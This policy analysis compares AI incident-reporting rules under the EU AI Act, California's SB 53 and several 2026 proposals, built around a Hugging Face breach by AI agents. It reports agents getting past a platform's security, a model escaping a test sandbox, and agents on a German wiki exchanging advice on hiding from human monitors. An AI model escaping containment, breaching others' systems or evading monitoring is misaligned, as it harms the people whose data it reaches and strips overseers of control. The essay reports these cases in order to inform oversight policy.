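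The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and can seek fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Insiders can report violations anonymously, and companies that build on someone else's model can complain to the Commission. The complaints tool for the general public does not cover the duties of general-purpose model providers, so the moderator of the German website could not have used it to complain that OpenAI had failed to report. California's portal is more open in this respect.

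In October the Commission revealed that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the act covers a model that escapes from a test. The act generally exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, though not tests in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx reports that experts doubt the act applies for this reason, but a Commission official said it can apply if a model breaks out and affects the EU market. The Commission has not announced that it has found a violation.

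Europe's lower reporting threshold led to a report of the most serious incident, while California's law did not. But under the European rules, the developer still decides first whether an incident meets the threshold, and there is a gap for models still inside the laboratory.

### Proposals since the breach

In July, Arnold and Llerena proposed basing the reporting requirement on the value of the information. A developer would report events that were unexpected, that revealed advanced abilities in fields such as biology or hacking, or that showed a failure of safety or security. Theft of a model and loss of control would be reportable even if they caused no harm. The Hugging Face breach would have been reportable on all of these grounds.

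The proposed test is also vague, because a developer could claim to have expected almost anything. Under the proposal, an agency could refine the categories by regulation as people learn which events matter, and drop those that have become routine. New York's new office can already add reporting requirements, so it could try this without new legislation. The proposal would keep the narrow, harm-based categories for more demanding disclosures, which is sensible because a one-page notice needs much less justification than an investigation. It would also let agencies ask for detail, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape and how long the company took to notice.

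On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for any attempt to get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, as reported in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, calls this a narrow definition of a serious incident. The definition closely fits the Hugging Face breach, in which agents got past the platform's security and reached five datasets, but it does not cover an attack on a developer's own systems or a model that hides its work from its developer.

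The proposal also concerns monitoring, but its published wording does not require companies to tell the state what they find, so the breach would not have become reportable. Combining it with a reporting duty would answer the strongest objection to a lower threshold, which is that companies could avoid having to report by not monitoring.

*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report of 10 November, is more cautious. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and they list how incident information is sorted among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Their summary does not propose a new trigger, so it does not settle whether a developer should have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. Sorting matters more as the reporting threshold falls. Cal OES would have to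 do the sorting, and Michael Chen, one of the report's writers, has since joined the agency.

In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the recent hackings, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting document, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Gillian Hadfield, one of four outside experts who advised on it, had already argued for regular reporting of safety-critical information to governments in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), written with Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues.

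The Governor of California's announcement of 18 November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), recommends that the state "expand safety incident reporting" but does not define the new category. If legislators adopt the scope of the September order, a developer would have to report a breach like the one at Hugging Face. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. Without a simpler definition, the shorter deadline would make matters worse, because companies that cannot establish deception in 15 days will have even less time to do so.

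The recommendations also include a power to order an immediate shutdown. UA.News describes the trigger as compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk of losing human control, so officials would not have to wait for casualties. Cal OES would investigate after each order. The shutdown power would give early reports a practical use they now lack. The recommendations are not binding until the legislature acts. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

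A lower reporting threshold would still depend on companies reporting honestly. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies comply, which leaves enforcement reliant on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

No federal law requires AI developers to report safety incidents, so there is no federal threshold to lower. Delo notes that the accord six companies signed at the White House in September sets no deadlines and no duty to notify regulators. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin sees signs that mandatory reporting to Congress could attract enough votes in both parties to survive a presidential veto, though he is unsure.

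### Three events under each rule

The proposals differ most on events less dramatic than the Hugging Face breach. The table's stolen-weights example is a hypothetical in which an outsider copies a frontier model and nobody is hurt.

| Rule | Hugging Face breach | Agents' use of the German website | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 today | No, according to Cal OES | Doubtful | No |
| EU act and Code | Yes, and OpenAI reported it | Unclear; OpenAI had not reported it by mid-September | Yes, under the Code |
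| Arnold and Llerena | Yes | Probably, as a safety failure | Yes |
| OpenAI's August proposal | Monitoring only | No | No |
| California's recommendations | Yes, if they follow the September order | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition |
| Confidential channel, as in aviation | Only if someone chose to report | Only if someone chose to report | Only if someone chose to report |

The case for a lower reporting threshold is easiest to make for stolen model weights. The company can confirm the theft without judging whether the model is deceptive or how it might cause a catastrophe, such thefts should be rare, and the danger is greatest in the days before anyone uses the copy. The state seems to gain little by waiting for an injury.

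The German website is the hardest case. The agents took over an almost abandoned site and did little damage, and a rule that covered every unwanted post by an agent would produce the flood of reports that its critics fear. But the agents were also exchanging advice on how to hide from human monitors, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. A trigger based on harm to the website would miss the event, and so would OpenAI's trigger, because editing an open wiki bypasses no security controls. A trigger based on agents evading their developer's monitoring would cover it, but only if the developer was looking for such evasion.
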